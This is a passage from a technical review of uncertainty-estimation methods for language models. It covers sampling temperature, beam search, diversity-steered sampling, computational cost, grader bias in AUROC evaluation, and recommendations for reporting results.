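At a temperature of zero, all the samples agree, so every question has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. At very high temperatures, nonsense becomes a likely sample even for questions the model answers reliably at lower temperatures. The table shows the entropy for two questions with two possible answers each. At temperature 1, the model gives the more likely answer a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second.

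| Temperature | Entropy, 0.9 question | Entropy, 0.6 question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.126 |

The 0.6 question has the higher entropy at every temperature, so exact probabilities would always rank the two questions correctly. The difference shows up in samples only if it is larger than the sampling noise. At temperature 0.1, ten sampled answers to the 0.6 question have an 84% chance of all matching.

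The best sampling temperature varies between models and tasks. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on four datasets, with five samples per question. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of elementary math problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it was 1.0.

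Their remedy is to draw each of the five samples at a different temperature, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0. Averaged over all the scores they tested, the AUROC was 3.77% below that of the best fixed temperature, which one can only identify after seeing the test results. It was 5.34% below with the temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets, and 5.85% below with a random one.

These averages combine scores that respond differently to mixing temperatures. For count-based semantic entropy, the average shortfalls in the paper's table are 2.3% with mixed temperatures, 4.5% with the temperature that worked best elsewhere and 6.0% with a random one. For P(True), where the model gives the probability that its own answer is true, mixing temperatures did worse than picking one at random (9.2% against 6.5%). Mixing is therefore a reasonable default for comparing samples when there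 is no labeled data for tuning. But the five answers then come from different distributions, so their shares don't estimate the model's probabilities at any particular temperature.

Researchers with labeled data can tune the temperature instead. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fixed rules of thumb give poorly calibrated confidence, and that optimizing a single temperature improves both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither remedy works for a model whose temperature can't be changed, such as Claude Fable 5.

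Small tests can also make temperature look more important than it is. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compares the accuracy of reasoning in which entropy changes steadily in one direction with that of all other reasoning. The gap was 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 cases at each temperature, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the differences between temperatures may be due to chance.

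### Duplicate answers and beam search

When answers are short, many samples are exact copies of earlier ones. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. For answers of two to four tokens, roughly 30% to 50% of the samples were duplicates, compared with about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more.

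Duplicate answers are useful when a model returns only text, because counting them is the only way to estimate how probable an answer is. When the model also returns token probabilities, one copy gives the answer's exact probability, so calls that produce more copies are wasted.

Fadeeva and colleagues use beam search instead, which keeps the $M$ most probable partial answers at each step and ends with $M$ different answers $b_1, \dots, b_M$. They weight each one by its probability and compare it with the model's greedy answer $y^*$:

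$$U(y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \bigl(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

Suppose the greedy answer has probability 0.70, two others have 0.20 and 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 is spread over many more. If all the other answers have similarity 0 to the greedy one, the true dissimilarity is 0.30. Three beams give an estimate of $0.26/0.96 \approx 0.27$ every time. Three random samples can only give estimates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

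The table gives prediction rejection ratios (0 is random, 1 is ideal) with ten answers per question, averaged over six question-answering datasets. The comparison function is an entailment model.

| Model | Dissimilarity, sampled | Dissimilarity, beam search | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.344 |
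| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.471 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.292 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.376 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.289 |

Beam search gave small gains over sampling for every model. On TriviaQA, it came close to its best result with three to five answers, while sampling improved more slowly as answers were added and stayed behind. The advantage was negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, where duplicates are rarer and a few beams cover less of the total probability.

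Fadeeva and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that beam search is guaranteed to have a lower error than random sampling if ten beams cover more than 84.2% of the probability. Ten beams covered that much for 22.7% of the questions. The proof uses the largest possible standard deviation of the samples' dissimilarities, but a guarantee would need the smallest. Suppose ten beams with the same meaning cover 85% of the probability and all other outputs mean something different. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, so the error is 0.15, while ten random samples have a typical error of 0.11. The experimental results don't depend on the proof.

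### Steering away from repeated meanings

Ten beams can still contain several wordings of one answer. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, avoid repeated meanings while the model is writing. Before each token, an entailment model compares every candidate continuation with the answers so far, and the sampler lowers the probability of those that are heading toward an existing meaning:

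$$\ln \tilde q(y_t) = \ln p(y_t) - \lambda \max_{s} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

Here $E$ is the average entailment probability in the two directions, $s$ runs over the earlier answers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Entailment models normally take complete sentences as input, so Park and Cho fine-tuned a small part of one to handle unfinished text.

Steering makes rare answers too common, so each sample gets a weight of $p/q$, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. For example, the original model might give two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the steered one gives both 0.5. If ten steered samples split evenly, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the weighted shares are 0.9 and 0.1 again. But a few heavily weighted samples dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size*, given by the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$,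 is about 6 out of 10 in this example. In the experiments, it stayed above 40% of the actual number of samples.

The table gives AUROCs for semantic entropy with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 16 samples per question, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.07.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
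| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Raising the temperature works less well than steering because it adds nonsense and varies the wording of answers as well as their meaning. An earlier method, which replaces an important word in a finished answer and has the model continue from there, did better than raising the temperature. It scored 0.77 on AmbigQA, slightly ahead of steering, and 0.74 on CoQA.

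### What the methods cost

Scoring $N$ generated answers by cosine similarity takes $N$ encoder runs, while computing a full matrix of entailment scores takes $N(N-1)$ runs. Going from 10 to 20 samples therefore doubles the generation and embedding work but raises the number of entailment runs from 90 to 380. Grouping answers by meaning usually takes fewer entailment runs than the full matrix.

Generation still often takes the most computation, because it runs the large model once per token, while the encoder and the entailment model are small and process a whole answer at once. A model that reasons at length before answering has to generate ten chains of reasoning to produce ten samples. Beam search with ten beams takes roughly as much computation as ten samples, but adds almost none if the application already uses beam search to produce its answers.

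Steering takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. If the sampler considers 20 candidate tokens at each step and the answers are ten tokens long, 16 answers require about 48,000 entailment comparisons, while comparing the finished answers requires 240. Steering also has to generate the answers one after another, since each depends on the ones before it. Park and Cho argue that the better estimates may justify the extra computation. But their tables compare methods using the same number of samples, and ordinary sampling could draw many more in the same computing time.

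### When the score and the grader share a bias

Nearly all the AUROCs in this field depend on a *grader*, a rule or model that marks each answer right or wrong. Park and Cho used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. In its usual form, it combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It's Paris" scores 0.67. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, so a grader with a threshold of 0.3 marks it wrong.

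Longer answers tend to have lower sequence probabilities because they have more tokens. If the grader marks a correct long answer wrong, a score based on sequence probability can be credited with predicting an error that the model didn't make. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that a bias shared by the score and the grader systematically distorts AUROC.

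The distortion can be large. Suppose 50 answers are right and 50 are wrong, half of each group is long, and an uncertainty score consists of nothing but length. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks the 25 long right answers as wrong, it leaves 25 right answers, all short, and 75 supposedly wrong ones, of which 50 are long. The AUROC is now

$$\frac{50}{75} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{25}{75} \approx 0.83$$

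If the grader had marked 25 right answers as wrong at random, a score with an AUROC of 0.5 would have stayed there on average, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have dropped to 0.70. Random grading mistakes make any score that does better than chance look worse, but they don't favor one score over another.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, using seven graders. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty scores when the grader measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. To check the graders, they had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model judges and AlignScore, which checks factual agreement, agreed best with the human labels.

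Language-model judges can share other biases with an uncertainty score. If the same model judges the answers and helps to compute the uncertainty, its mistakes in the two tasks may coincide. AlignScore raises a similar concern, because its training data include entailment tasks. A shared bias could explain why entailment-based similarity was clearly best for translation in the LM-Polygraph benchmark when answers were graded with AlignScore, but not with COMET. Another possible explanation is that AlignScore is better at detecting the errors that matter.

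### Thresholds and circular labels

Many graders produce a number, so researchers must choose the threshold at which an answer counts as correct. The sentence about Paris is correct at a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.1 but wrong at 0.5. Santilli and colleagues list published ROUGE-L thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. They found that the best threshold depends on the task and on how wordy the answers are, and that a bad one can give nearly every answer the same label. Chen and colleagues reproduce a figure from earlier work showing that the ranking of uncertainty scores changes with the threshold. Park and Cho, however, found the same trends when they also tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5.

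Grading with cosine similarity is especially risky when the uncertainty score also uses it. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* marks an answer correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's is above a threshold, then computes the uncertainty score from the same embeddings. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the Laplacian eigenvalues and 0.65 for token entropy.

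Part of that lead could be circular. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, one encoder gave an average cosine similarity of only 0.36 between a bare answer and a full sentence with the same content. If a model always answers "Paris", but half the time in a full sentence, the embeddings are spread out and the measured uncertainty is high. If the reference is the single word, the grader also marks the full sentences wrong. High uncertainty then coincides with answers marked wrong, which raises the AUROC. The opposite error has the same effect. If the encoder gives "The capital is Madrid" and "The capital is Paris" nearly the same embedding, the measured uncertainty is low and the grader accepts both. Having people or an unrelated model regrade the same answers would show how much of the lead is real.

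### Different methods flag different questions

Two scores can have similar AUROCs and still disagree about which questions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B on the QASC dataset and took the most uncertain 10% of questions under each of three methods. They measured the overlap between these sets of questions with Jaccard similarity.

| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
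|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

The last row shows the overlap expected by chance. If each top-10% list has 100 questions, a similarity of 0.080 means that two lists share about 15 questions, compared with 10 for random lists. Even the two most similar lists, at 0.224, share only 37. A developer who sends the most uncertain tenth of answers to a human reviewer would therefore send mostly different answers depending on the method.

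Chen and colleagues see the low overlap as evidence that the methods differ fundamentally in what they identify as uncertain. Ties may explain part of it. Semantic entropy from a few samples takes only a few values, so a cutoff at exactly 10% can fall among many questions with the same score. Low overlap can also be useful, because two scores that each predict errors somewhat but flag different questions are good candidates for combining.

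### What a study should report

Chen and colleagues compare reporting only the best result after extensive tuning to *p-hacking*, which means trying many analyses and publishing the one that works. They propose averaging AUROC over a range of settings, such as all temperatures from 0 to 1. This discourages cherry-picking, but it also lowers the score of every sampling method by including temperatures near zero, where these methods can't work and nobody would use them. Showing the AUROC at several temperatures is more informative than a single average.

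For someone else to use or compare a result, a study should report at least:

- the exact model, the prompt, the temperature, top-p and the number of samples per question, with results for more than one temperature and sample size
- the encoder or entailment model, the aggregator, and whether averages include self-pairs
- which questions the researchers used to choose the settings, which should not be the ones they used for the final test
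- the grader and its threshold, how often it agrees with people on a sample of the answers, and the AUROC of answer length alone
- the number of right and wrong answers, with a margin of error. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about 0.05 with 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones, and about 0.12 with 20 wrong and 480 right
- the share of wrong answers for which all the samples agreed
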